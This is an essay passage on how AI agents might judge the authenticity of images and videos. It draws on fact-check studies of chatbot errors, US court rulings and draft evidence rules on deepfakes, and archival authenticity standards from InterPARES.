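When users challenged Grok about the Gaza photograph, it first said it based its answers on verified sources, then eventually admitted the error. The next day it told other users that the photograph came from Yemen. An admission in one conversation does not update the model, so the next user gets the old answer unless the system finds better evidence.

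A published fact check can lead chatbots to correct their answers. In Full Fact's second round of tests, after publication, every chatbot that had accepted the Ryanair picture corrected its answer, as did those that had mistaken a Green Party candidate's Bengali-language campaign video for an election celebration. Grok and a Gemini model cited the charity's own articles when they corrected other answers. Full Fact's 27 entries on images and videos list 54 wrong answers from before publication, six of which reappear in its list from afterwards. If Full Fact repeated every question, about nine in ten of the errors had gone, though some chatbots may have switched to a vague answer instead of a correct one.

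This is encouraging for retrieval but provides little evidence about whether chatbots can check an image. It also comes too late to help the first people who ask, since they ask because no fact check exists yet.

The six answers that stayed wrong need a different explanation, because a correction was online. Gemini 3.1 Pro still called the fire in the Emirates AI-generated and misdated the march. Grok still described two fakes as real, including a picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant, and the two Gemini 2.5 models still described the picture of Earth as real.

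Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, studied a similar failure with textual facts that had recently changed. In one case they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a light OpenAI model, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, five months after someone else had taken the job. With its normal web search, Luna answered from snippets, the short extracts on a results page, in 53.6% of the cases where it searched.

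The researchers then gave seven model configurations the same fixed search results. Answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. That gap could partly reflect which questions the models opened pages for. A more direct test used 50 claims about sport. The open-weight model gemma-4-31b endorsed the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the right page among the results, and never when the researchers put the page in its prompt.

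So an agent that finds a fact check should open it before answering, though this won't always be enough. A smaller model, qwen3-8b, still endorsed the old claim in eight of 49 cases with the page in its prompt, down from 16. Walters and colleagues also tracked which answer the model favoured at each of its internal layers. In the failures, the new answer often ranked higher at first, but the old one ranked higher in the final layers. Images may not behave in the same way, but Grok's return to Yemen looks like an old answer replacing a newer one. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, similarly reports that leading models check facts poorly even with web search, and do better when researchers supply high-quality evidence.

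Corrections in favour of genuine pictures are also scarce. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 in which users asked Grok whether a post was true. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. But only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes' rate a claim true or mostly true, and X does not display Community Notes that confirm a post. An agent that wrongly rejects a bystander's photograph will therefore seldom find an article that corrects the mistake. AFP and PolitiFact did publish such articles about Gaza and Los Angeles, but only after the accusations had spread.

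About 5% of the answered requests were about whether an image or video was authentic. The sample covers a tenth of the requests that used a few set phrases, so the full number would be roughly 15,000 in two months, not counting posts where a picture supports some other disputed claim. Across all topics, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named or linked a source. Most of the rest referred vaguely to reports or searches, so readers had no specific source to check.

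## How courts decide whether a video is authentic

In *State v. Amyda*, decided on 9 October 2026, the Iowa Supreme Court ruled on a video that showed someone sexually abusing a woman while she was asleep. The woman, who had received the video, recognised her bedroom, clothing and body, and identified the defendant, Max Amyda, by a distinctive tattoo on his hand. Brown (2026) reports in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* that police never recovered the recording device and couldn't establish the file's digital history. The trial court admitted the video anyway, and a jury convicted Amyda of third-degree sexual abuse.

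A reverse image search is little use with a private recording, so the court relied on one person's knowledge of private details.

Amyda's lawyer argued that the prosecution needed a witness who had seen the events or could explain how someone had recorded them. He also invoked the best-evidence rule, which usually allows a copy unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity. He said AI's ability to make convincing fakes raised such a question. The court rejected both arguments because circumstantial evidence can authenticate a video, and the lawyer had pointed only to famous deepfakes, not to anything suspicious about this recording. The decision was unanimous, according to *Nyemaster Goode*, an Iowa law firm's page of case summaries on LexBlog.

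### The routes to authentication

Iowa's rule matches Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern trials in US federal courts and serve as a model for the states. Under Rule 901(a), the party offering an item (the proponent) must produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what the proponent claims it is.

Whether an image or video is authentic depends on what it is claimed to be. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) includes minutes of a May 2026 discussion by the committee, a group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence. A Justice Department lawyer worried that a defendant charged over AI-generated images of child abuse might use a rule against deepfakes to keep those images out of the trial. The committee's reporter, the law professor who prepares its drafts, replied that the rule wouldn't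 apply because the prosecution would be offering the images as AI-generated. Similarly, the Eiffel Tower picture is authentic if offered as an example of what OpenAI's tools can produce, but not if offered as a photograph of a protest.

Rule 901(b) lists ways to authenticate an item. Three of them matter most for video:

- **Testimony of a witness with knowledge, 901(b)(1).** A customer who saw a robbery testifies that the video shows what she saw.
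- **Distinctive characteristics, 901(b)(4).** The item's appearance and contents, together with the circumstances, indicate what it is.
- **Evidence about a process or system, 901(b)(9).** The shop's manager explains how the camera records and stores footage, and shows that it does so accurately.

Courts use two theories of how a photograph or video can prove something. Under the "pictorial testimony" theory, the picture illustrates what a witness already knows, and because the witness vouches for the scene, it hardly matters who held the camera. Under the "silent witness" theory, the picture is evidence of something that perhaps no witness saw, so the party offering it has to show that the recording process is reliable.

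Amyda's case doesn't fit either theory well. The victim was asleep, so she couldn't say that the video matched her memory of the abuse, and nobody could describe the camera. But she could identify details in the picture, which is authentication by distinctive characteristics.

Another Iowa case, *State v. Manning* (2025), involved a recording of a screen. According to the opinion, published on FindLaw, the company QuikTrip gave a detective the wrong time stamps for its surveillance footage, and he noticed too late to obtain the right clip. That left a police officer's bodycam recording of the footage as it played. According to a summary on Casemine, a legal database, the Iowa Supreme Court held that the prosecution at first failed to lay a proper foundation through that officer because he lacked knowledge of the surveillance system. It nevertheless reinstated the conviction, which a lower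 court had reversed over the authentication.

An agent that downloads a video is in much the same position as the officer. It can record which page the file came from and the time of the download, but it has no information about the camera.

Some courts have required much more. In *United States v. McMillan* (1974), a federal appeals court used a checklist for sound recordings. Among other things, the proponent had to show that the device worked, that its operator was competent, that nobody had changed the recording, and how it had been preserved. Iowa declined to adopt this test in 1978. When a defendant named Talley asked for it again, the Court of Appeals of Iowa (2024) noted that decision and quoted an earlier statement about the authentication requirement, that "the foundational bar is low". The prosecution could hardly have used Amyda's video under the McMillan checklist.

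#### Certificates, hashes and custody

Since 2017, a written certificate from a qualified person can replace some live testimony. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system, such as a camera system's log. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. This certificate typically states that the original and the copy have the same hash.

Neither certificate proves that the content is true. Furman points out that, under the official note to Rule 902(13), a certificate "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable". If someone saved a deepfake on a phone, a technician could copy it perfectly and truthfully certify the copy.

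A chain of custody records who handled a piece of evidence after it was collected. Suppose an officer seizes a phone containing a video on Monday, a laboratory copies its contents on Tuesday, and each person signs for it. The record makes it unlikely that anyone swapped or edited the video after Monday, but someone could have edited it before then. If the chain has a gap, courts commonly trust the evidence less rather than automatically excluding it.

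### Admission and weight

When a judge admits a video, the judge has not found it genuine. The jury decides that, along with how much the video proves, which lawyers call its weight. Several standards of proof apply along the way:

| Standard | What it requires | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence sufficient to support a finding | A reasonable juror *could* find the fact more likely than not | Authenticity under Rule 901(a) |
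| Preponderance of the evidence | Whoever decides *does* find the fact more likely than not | Most other preliminary questions for the judge; most civil verdicts |
| Proof beyond reasonable doubt | The jury has no reasonable doubt | Guilt in a criminal trial |

A judge who thinks a video is probably fake must still find it sufficiently authenticated if reasonable jurors could conclude that it is authentic. The judge might exclude it under another rule, for instance because it would unfairly prejudice the jury. If the video is admitted, the opponent can dispute its authenticity again before the jurors and call experts.

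"The court admitted the video" is a much weaker statement than "the court found the video authentic", and an agent that reads about an admission ruling in the news could easily confuse the two. In *Amyda*, the jury's guilty verdict is more informative about authenticity than the admission ruling, although jurors reach a verdict on all the evidence and don't say what they thought of each exhibit.

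Judges often handle a deepfake claim by saying that it "goes to weight", meaning that the jury should decide how much to trust the video. The committee's minutes describe a court that did this when a criminal defendant said that a video of him committing a sexual assault was a deepfake. In another case, a court in the Eastern District of Virginia held that a witness's testimony was enough to authenticate a video despite a credible claim of fabrication.

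### A matching scene in New York

On 17 February 2026, eight months before *Amyda*, New York's highest court reached the opposite result in *Matter of M.S.* The Court of Appeals ruled 4–3 that recordings from a hacked security camera were inadmissible, as the law firm Pryor Cashman's *New York Court of Appeals Gives Lawyers Powerful Arguments to Challenge Admission* recounts. A family court had relied largely on the recordings when it found that a mother had failed to protect her daughter from abuse. An intermediate court had upheld that finding and treated doubts about the recordings as affecting their weight, not their admissibility.

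*New York's Highest Court Grapples with Video Evidence*, from the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King, gives the majority's reasons. The clips surfaced in bizarre circumstances and were recovered long after they were made. The majority also held that a clip's accurate depiction of a particular place is no longer enough. Because deepfakes are now common, comparing a video's details with what a witness knows has become a more suspect way to authenticate it.

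The two decisions don't strictly conflict, because the New York court applied its own state's case law, but they disagree about how strongly a match supports authenticity. Suppose a video has a 50% chance of being genuine before anyone checks the details, and a genuine video would certainly match the witness's bedroom. A match raises that chance to 99% if only one fake in a hundred would also match, but to only 67% if half of all fakes would. Image generators have made the second situation more common, since anyone with a few photographs of a room can now make a video set in it.

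The value of a matching detail therefore depends on who could have known it. Nearly everyone knows what the Eiffel Tower looks like, but few people know what a woman wore to bed on a particular night. This makes *Amyda* easier to defend than a rule that any match will do. The New York recordings are harder, because a person with access to a camera's feed has a large supply of genuine footage to imitate. (Nothing in this reasoning suggests that the New York clips were fake, only that a match with the location couldn't rule it out.)

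The committee's reporter described a New York decision, evidently this one, in which the dissent objected that the majority had changed the burden of proof, so that anyone offering a video as evidence would have to show in every case that it is not a deepfake. The objection is serious because, in a child abuse case, the people who could vouch for a recording are often very young or are the people under suspicion.

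### The draft rule on deepfakes

Draft Rule 901(c) is a compromise between trusting a match and demanding proof in every case. The committee has worked on AI since 2023. Law professor Rebecca Delfino made an early proposal to have judges, not juries, decide whether evidence is authentic. She says in Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* that the committee dismissed it "out of hand". In November 2024 the committee considered a version of 901(c) for "potentially fabricated or altered electronic evidence", according to *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*.

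The May 2026 draft is narrower and applies only to alleged fabrication by generative AI. It has two steps:

1. The party challenging the item must present evidence sufficient to support a finding that generative AI fabricated it, in whole or in part.
2. If the challenger does so, the item is admissible only if the proponent shows the court that it is more likely than not authentic.

(The covering report at one point assigns the second burden to the opponent. The text of the draft makes clear that this is a slip.)

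A challenger would also have to give reasonable notice before trial, unless the court decided otherwise. The draft applies even to items certified under Rule 902, so a matching hash would not exempt a video from the inquiry.

Amyda would probably have lost under this rule too. His lawyer offered no evidence about the particular video, so he would have failed at the first step, and the ordinary low standard would have applied. But if he had found an ordinary photograph of the bedroom from which someone had plainly generated the scene, the prosecution would have had to persuade the judge that the video was probably authentic. The victim's recognition might not have been enough. According to the draft's explanatory note, a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily meet the higher standard, because the witness may sincerely mistake a deepfake for a real video.

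The first step could be too hard or too easy. The Justice Department's representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, asked how a challenger could ever produce evidence of fabrication if AI fakes are undetectable. The reporter conceded the difficulty but suggested that there would be other signs, such as the device an item came from or its placement among genuine items. Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee, worried that a defendant might clear the first step with a sworn statement that he isn't the person in the video, even if he is guilty. The reporter replied that a judge would still have to find the statement sufficient.

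#### Whether courts need it

Furman gave three reasons to treat AI fakes differently from older forgeries: AI fakes are very easy to make, they are very hard to detect, and juries find it difficult to disregard a recording of a defendant doing something.

Other members were unconvinced because courts have long dealt with forged signatures, often with expert witnesses, and presenting fabricated evidence is already a crime. Shapiro added that a special rule might encourage parties to claim that evidence is deepfaked, which would delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. The point about incentives seems to me harder to answer, because nobody has tried the rule.

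At the committee's request, the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, surveyed all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges about deepfake evidence. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* dates the results to 25 March 2026. Of the 931 judges who replied (45% of those asked), only 15, or 1.6%, had dealt with a deepfake challenge. Among the rest, 82% said they would require some initial showing before considering such a claim, much as the draft would, and a narrow majority wanted the rules amended.

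The survey counts challenges to authenticity, so it would not include a fabricated video that nobody questioned. It also excludes state courts, where Furman expects more of these disputes, for instance in family cases.

In May the committee decided to hold back the draft but keep it ready in case it is needed, and to hear from technologists and litigators in the autumn. The rule could not have taken effect before December 2028 even if the committee had published the draft that summer, and Furman acknowledged that the extra consultation would add another year. The committee also held back proposed Rule 707, which would apply the reliability tests for expert testimony to AI output that a party offers without an expert.

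According to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the October 2026 symposium was meant to decide whether the drafts are necessary and, if so, how to make them workable. The project seems to have lost momentum since. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" it, amid concerns about burdens on litigators and how to define AI. Rule 901(c) remains a draft with no legal force. The Canadian Judicial Council issued guidance in 2026, but such guidance only advises judges and doesn't change the standard a party must meet.

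### Two fabrications that reached a court

*Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, is the best-known case of a court catching a fake video. The plaintiffs submitted a video that supposedly showed a witness speaking. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed a monotone voice, a fuzzy face and repeating expressions. She concluded that the video was AI-generated and dismissed the case as a sanction in September 2025. A 2026 court opinion, available on FindLaw, describes the case as apparently one of the first in which a trial court faced deepfake video evidence.

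The judge caught this fake by looking at it, which will work less often as generators improve. The plaintiffs had put their names to the exhibit and lost the whole case because of it. That penalty may be a more durable protection than visual inspection.

In a Texas case, a grand jury indicted someone based on fabricated audiovisual material that a confidential informant had given the government. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the government later had the case dismissed without explaining why on the docket, and that the fabrication became public only at the informant's sentencing for obstructing justice. Rule-makers learned of the case because a judge mentioned it in a survey. Nobody has established that AI made the material, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination exposed the fabrication.

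The two cases cast doubt on whether courts have the problem under control. The crude fake failed in front of a judge, but the convincing one led to criminal charges before anyone could contest it. An indictment comes before cross-examination and any ruling on authenticity. An agent also decides whether to cite a video without either of these checks.

### An agent without an opponent

The Iowa court could use a low threshold because Amyda's lawyer could still challenge the video in front of the jury after the court admitted it. He could question the victim about how she recognised the hand and tell the jurors that the video was fake. He could also have called an expert. The threshold only had to keep out items that no reasonable person could accept.

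The federal rules rely on judges, jurors and cross-examining lawyers to assess authenticity, which may ask too much of them. *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), from Legal Theory Blog, presents a forthcoming law review article on the rules' unstated premise that these people can tell genuine from synthetic media well enough for the process to work. If that premise is doubtful in a courtroom, it is more doubtful for someone reading an agent's answer on a phone.

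The agent finds the video, decides whether it is good enough to cite and tells the reader what it proves. In a trial, people with different interests do these jobs. The reader could object, but usually sees only the agent's summary and perhaps a link, and has no advance notice, no expert and no witness to question.

Suppose an anonymous account posts a clip of a man hitting a cyclist, with a caption that names the man and the street. An agent finds that the shopfronts match a street map and the face resembles the man's profile picture. These matches could arguably be called distinctive characteristics, but Grok vouched for the fake picture of Elon Musk at the state dinner in roughly the same way. In *Amyda*, the details came from a woman under oath who knew the room, whereas the agent found these on public web pages, where a forger could have found them too.

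A caption also can't replace testimony. When an identified witness says "This is my bedroom" in court, the statement carries weight because the witness risks prosecution for perjury. The same words from an unknown account might come from the victim or from the person who made the fake. One committee member thought that criminal law would deter most litigants from offering deepfakes, but an anonymous uploader risks little more than losing the account.

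An agent can partly make up for this by looking for the opponent's case itself, searching for denials, corrections and earlier versions before it cites the clip. The first step of draft 901(c) is a sensible way to handle what it finds. If the man in the clip says only "that's AI", the agent should report the denial but not treat it as evidence of fabrication. If he produces the original footage, in which a different man hits the cyclist, the agent needs much stronger support for the clip than a matching street. Applied consistently, this approach prevents people from benefiting from the liar's dividend by merely asserting that a recording is fake.

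The draft works less well for agents when nobody has objected. In court, the lack of an objection is some evidence that a video is authentic, because the other side has a motive to object and has usually had time to examine the exhibit. A clip that has been online for an hour may be unchallenged because nobody who knows the street has seen it yet. An agent that waited for a challenge before checking would therefore be least careful with breaking news, which most needs checking.

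### The cost of a higher bar

If agents demanded more than courts do, such as a named photographer, an original file or a complete chain of custody, they would exclude many authentic videos. Amyda's video had none of these, and neither do most bystanders' recordings, which is why investigators who collect online video for war crimes cases have developed their own methods. A strict rule would also exclude authentic material unevenly, because companies and police forces have camera systems with logs and technicians to certify them, while a person filming the police from a window has a phone and may have good reason to stay anonymous.

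How high the bar should be depends on the cost of each error. Let *p* be the probability that a video is authentic, *A* the harm from relying on it if it is fake, and *R* the harm from rejecting it if it is genuine. The expected harm from relying on it is (1 − *p*) × *A*, and the expected harm from rejecting it is *p* × *R*. Relying on it is better when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

If relying on a fake video and rejecting a genuine one are equally harmful, the threshold for accepting a video is 50%, which is the preponderance standard. If relying on a fake is four times as harmful, the threshold is 80%. The maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer implies a threshold of about 91%, although courts refuse to put a number on reasonable doubt.

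No single threshold suits every answer an agent gives. A clip of a flooded street, cited as evidence that a town flooded, does limited harm if it actually shows the next town. The clip of the cyclist is used to accuse a named man of assault, so *A* is much larger. If the clip instead shows a police officer hitting a cyclist and is the only record of the event, *R* is larger as well, so the agent can't solve the problem by being cautious in one direction.

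Unlike a judge ruling on admissibility, an agent can show a video and say how much weight it deserves in the same sentence: "An unverified clip appears to show a man hitting a cyclist; I found no earlier copy and could not identify who filmed it." This lets the agent keep a possibly genuine recording available without vouching for it. But a caveat probably removes only some of a vivid recording's effect, which is the problem Furman raised about juries. For the clip that names a private individual, the agent would do better to leave out the name, or the clip, until it has evidence from someone who was there.

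Rule 901(a)'s threshold is therefore reasonable for deciding whether to investigate a video further, but too low for an agent to write "this video shows". Before writing that, the agent should at least believe that the video is more likely than not what the caption says, and it should be more confident than that when the claim could ruin someone. In Amyda's case, the best evidence available to an agent is the court record, because the court heard from the woman who recognised the room, which the agent cannot do.

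## How archivists decide whether a digital record is authentic

Archivists judge a document largely by what they can learn about how people made it and kept it. They rely on this history because an archivist who receives a hard drive seldom has an opponent to challenge its contents, as Amyda's lawyer could challenge the video in front of a jury. The archivist may also have to vouch for the contents decades later, when everyone who could testify about them has died.

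Archivists' method descends from diplomatics, the study of documents' form and origin. Scholars began it in the seventeenth century to expose forged charters, which people had used to claim land and privileges. They compared a suspect charter with genuine ones from the same office, because a forger who got the grant right could still get the seal or the wording of the date wrong. MacNeil explains in *Providing Grounds for Trust* that outward features such as layout, ink and seals were the first and most obvious proof of authenticity, but scholars could examine them only on the original.

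Luciana Duranti, an archival scholar at the University of British Columbia, adapted diplomatics to modern records in a series of articles between 1989 and 1992. From 1999 she directed InterPARES, an international project on keeping digital records authentic over the long term. MacNeil chaired the task force that wrote the project's authenticity requirements, published in 2002, and sets them out in *Providing Grounds for Trust II*.

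### Identity, integrity and truth

InterPARES defines a record as a document that someone made or received as part of a practical activity and set aside for action or reference. Examples include an invoice and an X-ray in a patient's file. *He Shoots, He Stores* (Bushey, 2008) applies this definition to digital photographs and lists photojournalism and criminal justice among the fields where they serve as records.

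A record is authentic if it is what its keeper presents it as and nobody has tampered with it. An archivist shows this by establishing the record's identity and integrity. As MacNeil explains, a record can keep its integrity even if some of its bits change, as long as nothing essential is lost or corrupted.

What counts as essential depends on the record's purpose. MacNeil gives the example of an email, where an authentic copy may reproduce only the text if it also shows the author, the recipients and the date. An authentic copy of a map, her other example, has to keep the colours. A photograph cited as evidence is more like the map. Shrinking it slightly is usually harmless, but cropping out half of a crowd is not.

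An edit can also change more than the editor intended. The Quantum Record's *Genealogists Warn that AI Image Generators Threaten Historical Records* compares versions of an old portrait of Margaret Thompson. Around 2020, someone used Photoshop to convert it to black and white, adjust the contrast and remove spots. In September 2025, someone used a Gemini image model for the same three tasks, but the model also changed her mouth and nose and left out her brooch. A log of only the requested edits would be identical for both versions and would omit the model's additional changes.

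A record can be authentic in this sense without being true. Archivists use "reliability" for a record's trustworthiness as a statement of fact, and "accuracy" for the precision of its content. If a photographer pays two men to pose as looters, and a news agency preserves the file perfectly, the agency holds an authentic but unreliable record. Duranti and Blanchette, in *The Authenticity of Electronic Records*, hold only the creator responsible for a record's reliability.

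When an archive vouches for a photograph, it confirms that the picture and caption are the ones the photographer filed. Murray and Sternfeld (2026) write in *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from a group of archivists and librarians led by the Library of Congress, that it is up to researchers to determine whether the caption is true. If an agent cites a photograph captioned as looting and writes "the archive confirms that looting took place," it overstates what the archive confirmed.

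Archivists also use "authentication" more narrowly than lawyers do. For InterPARES, it is a declaration that a record is authentic at a particular moment, by someone with the authority to make it. MacNeil's task force treated a digital signature as the equivalent of a medieval ruler's seal. A signature can support such a declaration, but InterPARES's *Principles and Criteria* denies that it is enough to establish a record's identity and integrity over the long term. One difficulty is that converting a signed file to a new format breaks the signature, even if the picture looks exactly the same. (Content Credentials also use digital signatures.)

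### Requirements for creators and archives

InterPARES has two sets of requirements. The benchmark requirements concern the creator, meaning the person or organisation that made or received the records and kept them for its own use:

| Requirement | What the creator should have done |
|---|---|
| A.1 Record attributes | Attached the facts of identity and handling to every record |
| A.2 Access privileges | Decided who may create, change, move or destroy records, and enforced this |
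| A.3 Loss and corruption | Set up ways to prevent, discover and correct both, such as backups and a log of changes |
| A.4 Media and technology | Protected records against decaying storage and obsolete software |
| A.5 Documentary forms | Settled what form the records of each procedure must take |
| A.6 Authentication | Made rules about who authenticates which records and how, if the law or the organisation requires it |
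| A.7 Authoritative record | Identified the official copy where several exist |
| A.8 Transfer | Decided which documentation must go with records that leave the system |

An archivist who finds that a creator met these requirements can presume that its records are authentic. The archivist infers this from how the creator made and kept the records, and so doesn't have to examine each one for signs of forgery. Most of the chatbots in the Tow Center's test started instead from what they could see in the picture.

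Law and archival theory have long presumed that records are authentic if their creator relies on them in ordinary business. A news agency that sells photographs, for example, loses customers if its dates are wrong, so it has a reason to keep them right. But because digital files are so easy to change, InterPARES also calls for evidence of good record-keeping.

The more benchmark requirements a creator has met, and the more fully, the stronger the presumption of authenticity. But MacNeil doesn't weight the requirements or set a passing threshold, so two archivists could agree on every fact about an agency's system and still disagree about whether to trust it. The stated aim is "circumstantial probability rather than certainty". Courts are clearer about how much proof is enough for a given purpose.

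The baseline requirements apply to an archive that has taken over the records and produces copies of them. The archive must meet all three before it can vouch for a copy:

- **B.1:** Its procedures for transferring, keeping and copying records protect their identity and integrity. This includes unbroken custody, security controls and content that stays the same after copying.
- **B.2:** It documents each act of copying, with the date, the person responsible, the copy's relationship to the record it received and the effects on form and content. If it knows that a copy is not fully faithful, it has to make this information readily accessible to users.
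- **B.3:** Its catalogue describes the records' context and the changes they have undergone since their creation.

The archive must also be a trusted custodian, which means it can protect the records and has no reason to alter them or let others alter them. Many publishers of video on the web fail this test. A police force, for example, may store footage securely but still have a motive to trim video of its own officers before posting it. An agent should therefore consider what a source could gain by altering a record, as well as how carefully it keeps its files.

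### From chain of custody to chain of preservation

Archives can preserve a parchment charter itself, but InterPARES found that they can preserve only the ability to reproduce a digital record. A computer stores a photograph as a string of bits, and software must turn those bits into an image before anyone can see it.

Unbroken custody, the traditional evidence that a record is authentic, is weaker evidence for digital records because converting them can change their content. Suppose an archive holds a video for 20 years, lets nobody else touch it and converts it to a new format when the old software stops working. If the conversion drops the second audio track, the custody is unbroken but the record has lost part of its content. InterPARES therefore replaced the chain of custody with a "chain of preservation", which covers every step of storing, maintaining, retrieving and presenting a record.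 No original survives this process, so a faithful copy of the content and form counts as equivalent to the original.

In *A metadata model for authenticity in digital archival descriptions*, Pacheco, Guardado Da Silva and Vieira De Freitas (2023) also conclude that archivists verify a digital document's integrity by keeping a log of its changes, since digital documents change constantly. The case of Margaret Thompson's brooch shows that the log must also record those changes accurately.

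Software can do some of this checking. In ARCHANGEL, a British project that ran from 2017 to 2019, researchers and the National Archives stored fingerprints of archived files on a blockchain, a ledger that many institutions hold jointly. Murray and Sternfeld write that the team tested it on a small collection of videos and looked for a way to detect tampering regardless of compression format, which an ordinary hash can't do. The test covered at most 256 minutes of material, and the method needs several institutions with the staff to run it.

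The risk to authenticity is greatest when a record moves between people or systems, or when someone replaces the hardware or software. A well-designed system can log every action on a record and let users see only copies. But as InterPARES points out, these controls work only inside the system. Almost every image an agent finds on the web has left the system that could have protected it.

When the agent's own tools shrink a photograph before the model sees it, they create another copy in the chain. B.2 suggests that the agent should record when it made the copy and how it differs from the file on the page, and tell the reader about the difference if it could matter. Shrinking rarely affects the claim that a street was flooded, but it could easily affect a claim that depends on a number plate. Similarly, the Archives and Records Association's *AI preparedness guidelines for archivists* advise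 archivists to leave original files untouched and make separate copies for AI to use.

### The record systems that InterPARES studied

InterPARES tested its ideas in four rounds of case studies of working computer systems. The systems managed, among other things, student records, patents, permits for transporting hazardous waste and the release of prisoners. The researchers began with a model of an ideal record, broken down into every element they could think of, and looked for those elements in each system.

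A surprisingly large number of the systems in the early rounds didn't appear to contain records at all. Users kept overwriting the contents, so nothing had a fixed form. Duranti and Blanchette conclude that most large databases used in electronic government and administration could not serve accountability, because nobody could later verify what they had contained. (In some cases the researchers had too little information for a detailed analysis, so the true number may be lower.)

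Where there were records, their creators relied mainly on general controls such as passwords, rules against changing finished records, logs and backups. They worried more about integrity than identity. Many were confident that these controls were enough, but MacNeil judges that this confidence was often "clearly misplaced". Systems recorded the facts of identity inconsistently, and many did not record links between related records.

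The project also aimed to list the features that prove authenticity for each type of record, as earlier scholars had done for charters. This failed because the features that mattered varied by institution and procedure. MacNeil compares this variety to the age of medieval manuscripts. For the same reason, an agent shouldn't expect a general list of visual features that mark a genuine news photograph. But it can learn how a particular agency credits and captions its pictures, and check a picture attributed to that agency against that practice.

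Duranti and Blanchette report that tight control over how people made and kept records protected authenticity better than anything in the records themselves. They found that digital authentication measures hindered long-term preservation. Canadian evidence law adopted a similar approach at about the same time, under which a party can satisfy the best-evidence rule for an electronic document by proving the integrity of the system that stored it.

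These studies are more than 20 years old and mostly concern office databases, so the details may not hold for today's photo archives. But a live web page is closer to one of those databases than to a record, because its publisher can overwrite a photograph without leaving a visible trace.

### One photograph in two places

Imagine that a news agency's photographer takes a picture of a flooded bus station on 3 March. The agency files it in its archive. In October, someone posts a screenshot of the picture on social media with the caption "Tonight's flood". The attributes in requirement A.1 show how much information the screenshot has lost:

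| Attribute | Agency's archive | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Author (who issued the record) | The agency | Unknown |
| Writer (who composed the content) | The photographer | Unknown, unless a credit is visible |
| Originator (whose account sent it) | The photographer's account | The posting account |
| Addressee | The agency's picture desk | The public |
| Action or matter | The photographer's caption | The poster's caption |
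| Dates | Taken, sent, received and filed | Posted |
| Archival bond (link to related records) | An assignment number shared with 60 other frames | None |
| Attachments | The photographer's notes | None |
| Offices responsible | The picture desk and the archive | None |
| Annotations | A later correction to the caption | None |
| Technical modifications | A log of cropping and conversion | Unrecorded |

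The archival bond may be the hardest attribute to fake. The other 60 frames show the bus station from different angles over an afternoon, and the agency filed them in March, before anyone had a reason to lie about what happened in October. A forger would have to produce a consistent set and get it into the archive on the right date. Annotations matter too, because if the agency discovers that it named the wrong town, it can correct its own caption, but the correction won't appear in the screenshot.

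An archivist therefore has good grounds to presume that the agency's copy is authentic. An AI agent can't fully check those grounds, because it sees the agency's public catalogue but not its access rules or change logs. It has to rely on the agency's reputation for most of A.2 to A.8, so its presumption is weaker than the archivist's.

There is no basis for presuming that the screenshot is authentic, but that doesn't make it false. When the presumption is weak or missing, InterPARES moves on to verification, which means examining the record itself and comparing it with what other sources say about it. The methods include:

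- comparing it with copies that someone has preserved elsewhere
- looking for it in a register of incoming and outgoing records
- analysing the content, or examining the file forensically
- studying the log of changes
- asking a trusted third party.

Comparison is enough to decide this case, because a reverse image search finds the same picture in the agency's catalogue with a March date. The agency's list of pictures sent out that day could serve as the register, and a picture editor could be the third party. The agent should cite the agency's copy and say that the caption on the post is false. The agent has not shown that there was no flood in October.

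Comparison works only if the copies have separate histories. Ten accounts that reposted the same screenshot provide no more evidence of its origin than one does. The agency's copy has a separate history because it reached the archive by another route and has been there since March.

### Images that are not records

Most images on the web are not records in the archival sense. Nobody knows who made them, no organisation's procedure produced them, and they have no link to other records. The first of InterPARES's fourteen principles limits any preservation policy to records, rather than digital objects in general. An agent that required a bystander's video to meet A.1 to A.8 would always reject it.

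The objection is right about the copy on the web, but that copy often comes from a record kept elsewhere. A woman who films a police charge has the clip on her phone, with its original date and between other clips from the same street. That sequence works much like an archival bond. For her 2016 thesis, *The archival trustworthiness of digital photographs in social media platforms*, Bushey surveyed and interviewed social media users, who saw long-term value in the copies on their own devices but quickly forgot the copies on the platforms. She also found that the platforms' procedures put photographs and their metadata at significant risk of alteration and loss.

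The agent can't open the woman's phone, but a reporter or a court may have examined the file. Searching for someone who has seen the original is often more useful than examining the compressed copy again.

Checking the attributes is also useful when most of them are missing, because the agent can then report what it did and did not find. A reader learns more from "I could not find out who filmed this or when, and the earliest copy I found is from 9 October" than from "unverified".

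The copy that an agent saves when it retrieves a file can also be a record, because the agent sets it aside for reference in the course of a practical activity. The log of the agent's other tool calls can link the copy to related records. The copy would be an authentic record of the retrieval and would let a reader check later what the agent saw, but it would not prove anything about the police charge.

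For some images, no record exists or nobody can find one. Archivists can't presume that these images are authentic, and they can do little to verify them without other copies or witnesses. An agent may still be able to tell from an image's content when or where it was made, but it can't use the image's history as evidence of authenticity.

### Archivists and AI since 2023

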